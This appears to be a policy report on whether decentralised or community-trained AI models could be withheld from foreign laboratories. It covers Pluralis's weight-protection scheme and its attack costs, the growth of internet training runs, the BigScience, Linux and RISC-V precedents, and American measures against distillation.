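Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker's share is between 0.001 and 1 per cent. They reason that the model needs far more computing than any one participant can supply. That may be true of a hobbyist or a small company, but a national laboratory with its own cluster could easily have 10 per cent of the computers in a network of volunteers and small firms.

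At that share, 3pR is 1.2 in the eight-stage example, and the approximation gives a "probability" of about 4,300, so it is no longer a useful bound. Under the full formula, the attacker has a 7 per cent chance of getting every stage in any one three-step period, and would probably succeed within minutes.

These calculations assume that the network randomly reassigns every computer at each step. Long and colleagues recommend leaving each computer at the stage it first receives, which makes the attack much harder. The attacker would have to hold all eight stages at once, or else withdraw its computers, wait and try again. With 10 per cent of the computers it would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts, with 30 per cent once in nine, and with half of them six times in ten.

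A state-backed laboratory could get half by bringing as many computers as everyone else combined, and it would need them only briefly. Matching the whole network's computing for an hour would take 0.07 per cent of the computing used in a 60-day training run, so the excludability ratio would be close to zero. The hard part is having that many suitable machines available at once, which rules out most attackers but not a leading laboratory, unless the network is enormous.

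The network could also require all of one participant's computers to hold the same stage. That would defeat this attack if the network could tell which computers belonged to the same participant. A laboratory that registered its computers under hundreds of names would get around the rule.

### What the tests showed

Long and colleagues tested whether the changes damage a model by applying 10,000 of them in succession to a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With the 16-bit formats common in large models, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. Applying the changes to a high-precision copy on disk and rounding only the version in use solved the problem.

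They recommend random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. Matrices that stretch some directions more than others make rounding errors grow much faster.

With a change every 30 seconds, the Llama model took about 3 per cent longer to respond, used 0.1 per cent more bandwidth and needed 10 per cent more GPU memory. Long and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI design, on 1.9 billion tokens of web text. The models were as good as those trained normally, and training took 1.6 per cent longer. Developers cannot use Adam, a very common method of updating weights during training, so Long and colleagues used a newer method called Muon. Adam keeps a record of squared gradients, which have lost their plus and minus signs, so nobody can convert the record when the matrices change.

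In the most important test for excludability, Long and colleagues assembled a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by taking each layer from a different time, then tried to repair it by fine-tuning. Before the repair, it predicted text about as badly as an untrained model, with a perplexity above 60,000. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. Reaching 17, a stricter target, took about 80 per cent.

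That makes the pieces worth surprisingly little, but the test favoured the defence. It put one layer in each stage, so every boundary between layers was mismatched. A large model divided into eight stages would have only seven mismatched boundaries, and the layers within each stage would still fit together. Repairing it might take much less than 60 per cent.

A strong attacker would also look for a method that takes less compute than retraining the whole model. It could leave the stages as they are and train only the one matrix it lacks at each boundary, which is the product of the changes it missed. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, seven such matrices contain about 117 million numbers, or 0.05 per cent of the number of weights in Qwen3-235B. Nobody knows how well this method would work on a large model.

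Long and colleagues considered calculating the missing matrix directly. An attacker that sees the same input pass a boundary at two different times can solve for the matrix that turns one set of activations into the other. Ordinary inputs rarely repeat, but an attacker that held an earlier stage on both occasions could send the same false activations each time. The network could detect that these differed from the activations of other copies and expel the attacker.

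An attacker might not need identical inputs. A rotation changes the direction of the activations but not their overall pattern, so the attacker might work out much of the rotation by comparing the statistics of many ordinary activations from the two times, without sending anything suspicious. The 60 per cent figure covers only repair by fine-tuning and doesn't show how much protection would remain against such an attack.

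All these experiments were simulations on single machines. Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in stages over the internet, but that run didn't test whether a well-funded laboratory could steal a model protected by changing matrices.

### What a foreign laboratory could still take

The design protects only the weights. Pluralis is willing to let the code, architecture, training settings and data be public, and participants need most of them to do their work. A foreign laboratory could copy them, which would save it research but not computing. If the laboratory had plenty of chips but few new ideas, they might be more valuable to it than the weights.

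The laboratory could also distill the model from answers bought through someone else, because owners can transfer their credentials. As with the sealed chips, this limits how much protection the design can give.

As with a sealed model, honest users can't study the weights or publish an altered version. Unlike with a sealed model, they also can't run it offline. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the design hinders safety research, and suggest having a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour. A user's question also passes through other people's computers, and whoever runs the first stage receives the text. Petals, an earlier project that ran models this way without protecting the weights, generated up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

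A smaller country that can't afford to train a frontier model could contribute computing to a shared one and receive part-ownership and some influence over its design, neither of which an ordinary open release provides. Singapore, for example, could help decide which languages a model learned instead of adapting Qwen after it was trained.

### Who could set a nationality rule

Nothing in the design excludes anyone by nationality. The founders could write a nationality rule into the software before training begins. After that, according to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, the participants collectively control any changes. If votes were allocated by ownership, a foreign laboratory that had contributed a large share of the computing would help decide whether it should be excluded.

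A government could order companies and residents within its borders to leave the network or refuse foreign customers. But it couldn't switch the model off, because the model keeps running as long as enough participants elsewhere together hold all the stages. Pluralis calls this the "No-Off Problem" in its own paper and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach. No single company could obey an order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

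A rule would also have to cover everyone who supplies computing, owns credentials or buys answers. Checking the suppliers alone would be difficult, because Long and colleagues want to let strangers join without a central authority to confirm who they are. They avoid such an authority because of the restrictions and overhead it would bring. The network could use the same checks as the owner of a sealed model, but front companies and rented servers could defeat them in both cases.

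The most reliable check would be a list of approved members. An earlier volunteer project used one to decide which computers could join its training run. A group of universities and companies from chosen countries could do the same, with each member proving its identity and holding a fixed stage. This would enforce the nationality rule and stop an attacker from collecting stages under false names. But strangers could no longer join freely, and Pluralis hopes they will supply most of the computing.

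## How large training over the internet has become

Withholding a jointly trained model from the participants who trained it is worthwhile only if a network of strangers can train a model that a strong laboratory would want. No known network had done so by late 2026. The largest documented run by such a network produced Covenant-72B and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Alibaba used ten times as much compute to train Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download.

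### Sending less data, less often

The simplest way to divide training among many machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to process. After each batch, the machines exchange their gradients, the changes to each weight calculated from that text, and all apply the average. Cables between machines in a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at home upload speeds, each exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training would require some 235,000 exchanges and so last about 5,000 years.

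In 2023 DeepMind researchers published the main remedy, a method called DiLoCo. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others only the total change in its weights. They took up to 500 local steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of copies. Using eight copies instead of one is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, Epoch AI calculates, a network with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

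Participants can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that combined 30 local steps with heavy compression. They divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers. At the usual 32 bits per number, a block takes

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in a block, using 2 bits for the value of each and 12 bits for its position:

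64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Compression made each exchange 146 times smaller. Participants also exchanged changes once every 30 steps instead of at every step, so they sent about 4,400 times less data in total (146 × 30). For a model with 72.7 billion weights, each participant sent about 2 gigabytes per 30 steps, compared with about 8.7 terabytes in ordinary training. Participants kept a running record of the changes they had not sent and added it to the next update, so small changes eventually had an effect.

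With 20 participants, each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training about 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model one seventh the size, the figure was 82 per cent.

This approach requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. For Covenant-72B that meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz objects in *Orion-100B* that almost nobody can join on those terms. His company, Macrocosmos, divides the model into stages, as Pluralis does, so that a participant can join with a single chip. The machines then have to pass activations to each other throughout training. Macrocosmos developed a way to compress these by a factor of 64, and Pluralis by a factor of 100.

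### The largest runs

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. Where the developers gave no total, the FLOP figure is calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | approved members, with up to 112 H100s |
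| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved members |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | anyone; over 1,700 consumer-grade chips |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | anyone with eight B200s; at least 70 in all, up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | home computers and rented machines |
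| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s in five American data centres |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | home computers and rented machines |

Pluralis also ran Node0. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the 13-billion-parameter run as a test of a new version of its system, which explains why that run used less text than the smaller model before it. Consilience was trained on Psyche, a network built by the American company Nous Research. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* says Psyche is meant to let anyone contribute idle chips, but the company chose the participants for this run.

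Parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a run. Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least computing. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, when the model had trained on only one token for every 90 parameters. Cruz presents it as a test of the system, not a finished model.

0G Labs (2026) called DiLoCoX-107B the largest decentralised model on record, a claim that calls for similar caution. The company says it trained the model in July 2025 over ordinary one-gigabit connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights and test results. Until outsiders can test those weights, they cannot judge how good the model is, and the company's claim shows at most that such a network can train a model of that size.

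Prime Intellect, the American company behind INTELLECT-1, moved away from training whole models over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, it improved Alibaba's QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. This kind of training is easier to spread out, because some machines can generate attempts at problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model while others update the weights. More than 800 machines contributed attempts.

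Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the much larger model that followed in late 2025, on 512 H200 chips, in a run that Epoch AI classes as centralised. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* describes a further round of training on INTELLECT-3. The company was founded to train models over the internet, but its best results came from centralised training that began with another developer's model.

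### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues tested three of the internet-trained models alongside two trained in ordinary data centres. Besides the MMLU exam, they used ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage.

| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
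| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama-2-70B with a little over half the compute. Better training text probably explains part of this result, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, it is good evidence that training a model of this size over the internet does not have to make it much worse. Such training can also go badly. Consilience used nearly five times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

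However, Llama 2 is more than two and a half years older than Covenant-72B, which does poorly against newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 2025, has a ninth as many parameters and scored 73 per cent on MMLU in the Apple researchers' tests of their lock. The conditions of the two tests may have differed, but Qwen3-8B's higher score is not surprising. If Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as the largest Qwen3 model, its training took more than three times as much computing as Covenant-72B's. Covenant-72B's developers also trained it on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, which they later extended to 8,192. That is too short for much of the programming work that laboratories now sell.

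INTELLECT-1 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computing to train. The Qwen model has less than a sixth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run.

A frontier laboratory would gain almost nothing from any of these models. A university with few chips might find Covenant-72B useful, but it could download a better model from Alibaba.

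### How fast the runs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. They still used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest centralised ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in frontier training was growing about five times a year, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate a gap of exactly 1,000 would close in

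log(1,000) / log(20/5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training would take five and a half years to catch up with the frontier, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times. Both figures assume that decentralised and frontier training keep growing at their current rates, and Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

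The runs of 2026 support that doubt. Consilience had already used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP when Epoch AI made its estimate. Growing 20-fold a year from there would require a run of nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026, which is more than Qwen3-235B took. Covenant-72B used a twelfth of the required amount, and the later runs in the table were smaller still. The forecast so far looks too fast, although one slow year doesn't end a trend and someone may have trained a larger model without announcing it.

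Epoch AI used two earlier projects to judge how far the networks could grow. Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and spending that much on AI chips would allow a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On that basis, Epoch AI thinks the growth could last another three to six years.

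Pluralis's founder relies more heavily on the comparison with Bitcoin. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* points out that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 chips Meta planned to buy. But comparing power use exaggerates Bitcoin's scale, since by Epoch AI's figures all of its equipment costs about as much as a single one-gigawatt AI site. Bitcoin's specialised chips also have few other uses, whereas the owner of an AI chip can easily rent it out. A training network has to pay at least as much as other renters, and it gets less training from each chip than a data centre would.

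It is still unclear whether decentralised networks can compete on cost. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, conclude that the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralised training is possible and needs to compare its costs with those of centralised training more rigorously. Cruz reports that Orion-100B trained about 65 per cent as fast as it would have with the same chips in one place. He also reports that the 16 A100s holding one copy of the model cost $20 an hour, against $50 for the eight B200s of a Covenant participant. But at their rated speeds the eight B200s do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic, so the A100s cost over 40 per cent more per operation, even before any time lost to communication.

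### Networks that admit anyone

Pluralis wants to keep the weights from participants, but most of the other networks publish them. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under an Apache licence, though every participant already had the complete weights because each trained its own copy. Prime Intellect and Nous Research restricted who could join the training of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, but they also published the weights, so the restriction didn't stop anyone from using the models.

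Covenant AI's network has no practical way to recognise a target developer, and nationality plays no part in registration or in the checks on participants' work. Participants register on a blockchain under identification numbers that can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues can say only that there were at least 70 participants. A validator tests a sample of the updates to see whether they improve the model. It also checks whether an update helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, a test that a participant who had copied someone else's work would probably fail.

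Open admission can make a training run unreliable. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to everyone in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately. For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos used only machines it had chosen, and it plans to return to open admission later.

### Pooling chips to get round a limit

A foreign government could use the methods for training over the internet without joining the existing networks. Many export controls and proposed AI rules are based on the assumption that training a strong model requires a large cluster of chips that officials can see and count. If a country could combine small groups of chips in different places, it would need fewer large clusters.

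*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes communities training over the internet from large companies linking their own data centres, which have much better connections and don't have to deal with strangers. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a method for training across distant data centres that copes better with slow connections and failing hardware and can mix different kinds of chip. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also addresses training across separate clusters with mixed hardware.

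Such methods would suit a country that has many older, domestic and imported chips in different places. They can't make up for a shortage of chips, because scattered chips do less useful work. Rahman estimates that training over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. China, whose laboratories complain mainly of too few chips, would lose a good part of its computing power by training this way. Better connections between its data centres would reduce the loss.

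A restricted team could also download a strong open-weight model and use scattered chips only for reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. This takes far less communication than training from scratch, and the team starts with a much better model than any distributed network has produced.

### Loss of control or a distraction

Rahman's simulations suggest that distributed training could exceed the computing thresholds in existing and proposed rules without any cluster large enough to attract attention. His evidence is thin at that scale. He based his main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models up to 300 times larger and networks with up to 250 times as many copies. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international limit on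 AI training, so he is looking for weaknesses in a system that doesn't yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* warns that officials could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the opposing view in its title, that the runs are too small to matter, and the record supports it. Companies that can afford frontier training can also afford proper data centres, and Epoch AI expects them to keep using those. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats distributed training as a serious threat to future controls, but notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

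The sceptics currently have the better case about community networks. Even if the largest network grew tenfold, it could only train a model to match one that Alibaba released openly in 2025. The concern about control is more convincing when a state or large company links its own sites, because it already has the chips, engineers and cables.

Governments could respond by registering chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. Rahman thinks these measures would work much better than watching internet traffic. Tracking chips would also help enforce limits on renting them abroad. Officials would need to know who owns the chips and how they are used, and covering smaller clusters would mean inspecting more universities and ordinary companies. Restricting the training methods would come too late, since DeepMind, Covenant AI and Pluralis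 have already published theirs.

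## Community projects: BigScience, Linux and RISC-V

A community that develops a technology together can restrict a target developer in up to three ways. It can choose who takes part in the work, what it releases, and on what terms others may use the release. These powers are separate, so a developer barred from the work can still download whatever the community publishes.

### How BigScience built BLOOM

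BigScience was a research collaboration that began in 2021 and released BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. Hugging Face and French researchers started it after winning a public grant of time on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. Training on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, four fifths of the compute used to train Covenant-72B and a twelfth of that used for Qwen3-235B.

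More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (*BigScience*, 2022) could trace contributions to the released work to 365 of them. The contributors lived in 38 countries, including China and Russia, and the largest group came from the United States.

BigScience divided its work among thirty working groups, which made decisions by consensus. Before moving ahead, a group had to address the concerns of everyone affected by the decision and everyone with relevant expertise. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help.

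Under these rules, participants would have found it hard to expel a national group. Hugging Face, which hosted the discussions, and the French bodies that ran the supercomputer were better placed to do so, but neither is known to have tried. Expulsion would have achieved little anyway, because working documents were public by default. BigScience's ethical charter, quoted in *Stronger Together* (2023), committed the project to sharing its internal meetings and progress.

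In 2023 the Chinese finance company Du Xiaoman used BigScience's full-size BLOOM model as the base for XuanYuan 2.0, a chatbot for financial questions.

### A licence with no clear owner

BLOOM's licence did not exclude Du Xiaoman on the basis of nationality. BigScience (2022) released the model under terms that let anyone use it free of charge, subject to 13 restrictions on harmful uses. Users must pass the restrictions on with any model they derive from BLOOM, including by distillation. The restrictions cover uses such as harassment, medical advice and automated legal decisions, and none mentions nationality or military use.

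If someone broke the terms, it is unclear who could enforce them. The licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", but BigScience never became a legal entity. Akiki and colleagues explain that creating one would have taken too long, and that employees of large companies could join an informal project more easily. The legal blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) raises the same problem about BigScience's next licence. If a company improves a BigScience model and one of the company's users then harasses somebody with it, it is unclear whether the victim, the company or BigScience would have a claim.

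A guide to that later licence, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, argues that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because someone could always enforce them. The original BigScience licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but that right is of little use against someone running a downloaded copy.

Nobody is publicly known to have enforced the BLOOM licence. Its terms have mostly troubled people who meant to obey them. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher who studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text objected to the requirement to disclose that text is machine-generated, writing that the clause affected their entire field.

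### Why Linux removed Russian maintainers

Linux is the free operating-system kernel that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Anyone may propose a change to it. Maintainers, listed in a public file, decide which changes go into their part of the code.

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, the project's second-in-command, removed a group of Russian maintainers from Linux's maintainers file. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* put the number at eleven, and heise online's *Linux* at twelve. Another kernel developer, Uytterhoeven (2024), complained that the explanation was vague and could allow abuse. Linus Torvalds (2024), who created Linux, replied to a similar question that he was not a lawyer and would not repeat what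 lawyers had told him.

Bottomley (2024), a long-standing kernel developer, explained the removals six days later. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list, known as the SDN list, of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. Lawyers had advised that nobody could be a maintainer if their employer was on that list, was subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or was owned by a listed company. Linux had to comply because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. In a second message, Bottomley explained that maintainers who wanted to return had to show that they didn't work for a listed company, and that lawyers at the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that supports the project, would check the evidence.

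heise online concluded that the people removed all worked directly or indirectly for sanctioned companies. That may be too generous to the process. In a comment on the news site LWN, kirr (2024) compared the file before and after the change and found that every maintainer with a Russian (.ru) email address had gone. Another reader pointed out that one address was on a personal website and that several used mail.ru, an ordinary email service. By early November the project had reinstated one of the maintainers, Abylay Ospan, which suggests that the first list went too far in at least one case.

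### What sanctions allow

In December 2024 another LWN commenter, geert (2024), was still waiting for a published policy. The next month the Linux Foundation issued guidance, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). The guidance is an interpretation, because OFAC has never clearly said how sanctions apply to open-source work.

American export rules generally exempt published software. Sanctions have no such general exemption, and people can break them without knowing it. Most sanctions programmes do exempt "informational materials", which appear to include existing source code. A maintainer can therefore accept an unsolicited fix from a sanctioned company, improve it and add it to Linux. Discussing the fix with the company's engineer, or asking for changes, could count as providing a service. The guidance also advises against accepting code that makes a sanctioned company's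 own processor work with Linux, even if it arrives through a third party.

A sanctioned Russian company can still download, alter and use Linux. But it loses the community's help, and it may have to maintain the software for its own chips and adapt it to every new version of the kernel, which is a real burden for a small chipmaker. A laboratory that wants an open-weight model would lose much less, because the weights are complete when it downloads them.

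Huawei engineers kept their positions. Huawei was on other American lists, but Bottomley said his own rule of thumb was that only companies on the SDN list were a problem.

### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is a standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out. Anyone can download the specification and build chips from it without paying a fee. Members of RISC-V International write and approve new versions, so joining gives influence over the standard but is not required to use it.

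The organisation behind RISC-V was originally an American foundation. In November 2019, six months after the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist, the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that it would move to Switzerland because members abroad were worried about American trade restrictions. It completed the move in March 2020. The published specification was already outside American export controls, so the move mainly protected foreign companies' right to take part. American members still had to obey American law.

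In October 2023 Reuters reported that members of Congress from both parties wanted to limit American work with China on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working on it with Chinese organisations. Eighteen members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department the following month. In April 2024 the department told them it was reviewing the risks but had to be careful not to harm American companies in international standards groups.

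No such restriction is known to have followed. If the department had adopted McCaul's proposal, American engineers might have had to leave the joint work while Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei stayed. The Chinese companies would have lost American expertise but kept the specification and gained influence over its next version. An international community that trained AI models would face the same problem if one government barred its citizens from working with certain members.

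### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory that publishes much of its work openly. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, the blacklist that already included Huawei. According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, officials judged that BAAI had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis.

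Suppliers need a licence to send an organisation on the Entity List anything subject to American export rules. Those rules don't cover published code or weights, and the Linux Foundation says that OFAC's limits on collaboration don't apply to an organisation that is only on the Entity List. Being on the Entity List therefore restricts an organisation's participation in open projects much less than being on OFAC's sanctions list.

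| Activity | Entity List | SDN list |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading published code or weights | allowed | generally allowed |
| Contributing code to an American project | allowed | one-way only, with exceptions |
| Discussing changes with American developers | allowed in public | probably forbidden |
| Signing an American project's contributor agreement | allowed | forbidden |
| Receiving unpublished American weights or code | needs a licence | generally forbidden |

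The listing did not cut BAAI off from open collaboration. BAAI later published RoboBrain 2.0, a model for controlling robots, in June 2025 and the image and video model Emu3.5 that October, both through Hugging Face. In mid-2025 the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that oversees a widely used AI toolkit, added a BAAI-led software library to its official collection of related projects. Some American partners may have stopped working with BAAI, which would be hard to see from outside.

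### Publishing to everyone or sharing with members

A community that publishes its weights cannot stop anyone from obtaining them. If it gives them only to approved members, it can refuse a target developer, but the weights will probably lose the American exemption for published material. Requiring registration or a fee does not necessarily forfeit the exemption, because the regulations count material available by subscription as published if anyone can buy the subscription.

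For now, losing that status might cause few problems with members in friendly countries, since the Commerce Department never enforced its control on closed weights. But the community would need a licence to share its model with BAAI, even if its members wanted BAAI to join. The department could also restrict other foreign members by letter, as it did with Anthropic's customers. A members-only project in China would face a similar problem under Beijing's draft rules, which would grant automatic licences for open releases but not for weights delivered directly to foreigners.

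Keeping the weights within a large membership would also be difficult. Suppose 1,200 people, as many as registered for BigScience, each received a copy, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

With 20 members, it would be 2 per cent. A community that wants to exclude a capable laboratory would therefore do better as a small group of institutions, but most universities and start-ups could not join.

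### Tiers, oversight and votes

Recent proposals offer a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it closed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers release models in tiers, based on tests of how dangerous they are. A developer could publish a model that passed and restrict access to one that posed a credible threat of misuse.

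The tiers sort models by risk, regardless of users' nationality. A target developer could download any model in the open tier, and would be denied a restricted one only if the people approving applications recognised the developer and refused access. Özcan and colleagues also note that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If only some countries adopted a tier, a foreign laboratory would have a reason to use a model from a country that had not.

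*AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) proposes a larger role for communities in overseeing models that people run on their own computers. It favours polycentric governance, in which several bodies share authority, along with legal protection for developers who act responsibly. One of its examples shows how little a community can do once a model is released. Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned on hateful posts from the message board 4chan, but people could still download it elsewhere.

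Blockchain projects make joint decisions differently, by letting holders of their digital tokens vote on the rules, usually with one vote per token. In an AI project, token holders could decide who may use a model or whether to publish its weights. Allen and colleagues found in August 2026 that mainstream AI developers had yet to really adopt this kind of governance.

Token voting is poorly suited to a nationality rule, because a foreign laboratory could hold tokens under many names, as it could with computers in Pluralis's network. If a proposal to exclude the laboratory needs two thirds of the votes cast, and holders of 10 per cent of all tokens vote for it, the laboratory can block it with slightly more than 5 per cent of the tokens.

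### Other reasons for community governance

BigScience gave more researchers a say in how a large model was made, and its organisers had no wish to exclude a foreign rival. Le Scao and colleagues say that before the project began, the research group EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China. BigScience approached libraries, universities and advocacy groups before it had settled its goals. It let participants work on lesser-used languages and subjects that mattered to them, even if the results didn't go into BLOOM. The work led to at least 16 papers besides those on the model and its data, and to a successor project, BigCode.

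The evidence that BigScience's participants benefited is limited. Only 24 people answered the organisers' survey at the end of the project. Almost 70 per cent of them said they would join another such project, though some disliked the dominance of English and wanted firmer direction. BigScience couldn't pay contributors, so it depended on people with the time to volunteer. Evidence of wider economic benefits is indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but acknowledge that few studies have measured the contribution of open-weight AI.

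Excluding people reduces these benefits for everyone else. Serge Semin, one of the maintainers Linux removed, was responsible for the driver for a storage controller designed by the American company Synopsys. When the project deleted his name from its list of maintainers, it also deleted the driver's entry.

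## The American measures of 2026 against distillation and rented chips

American companies kept their strongest models closed in 2026, but a foreign laboratory could still buy answers from those models and use the answers to train its own. It could also rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The companies and the US government tried to restrict both practices. Their measures target what a rival needs to keep up with the closed models and don't apply to open-weight models.

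### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories of getting access anyway, through resellers and fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, from about 24,000 accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

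The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's skills in programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

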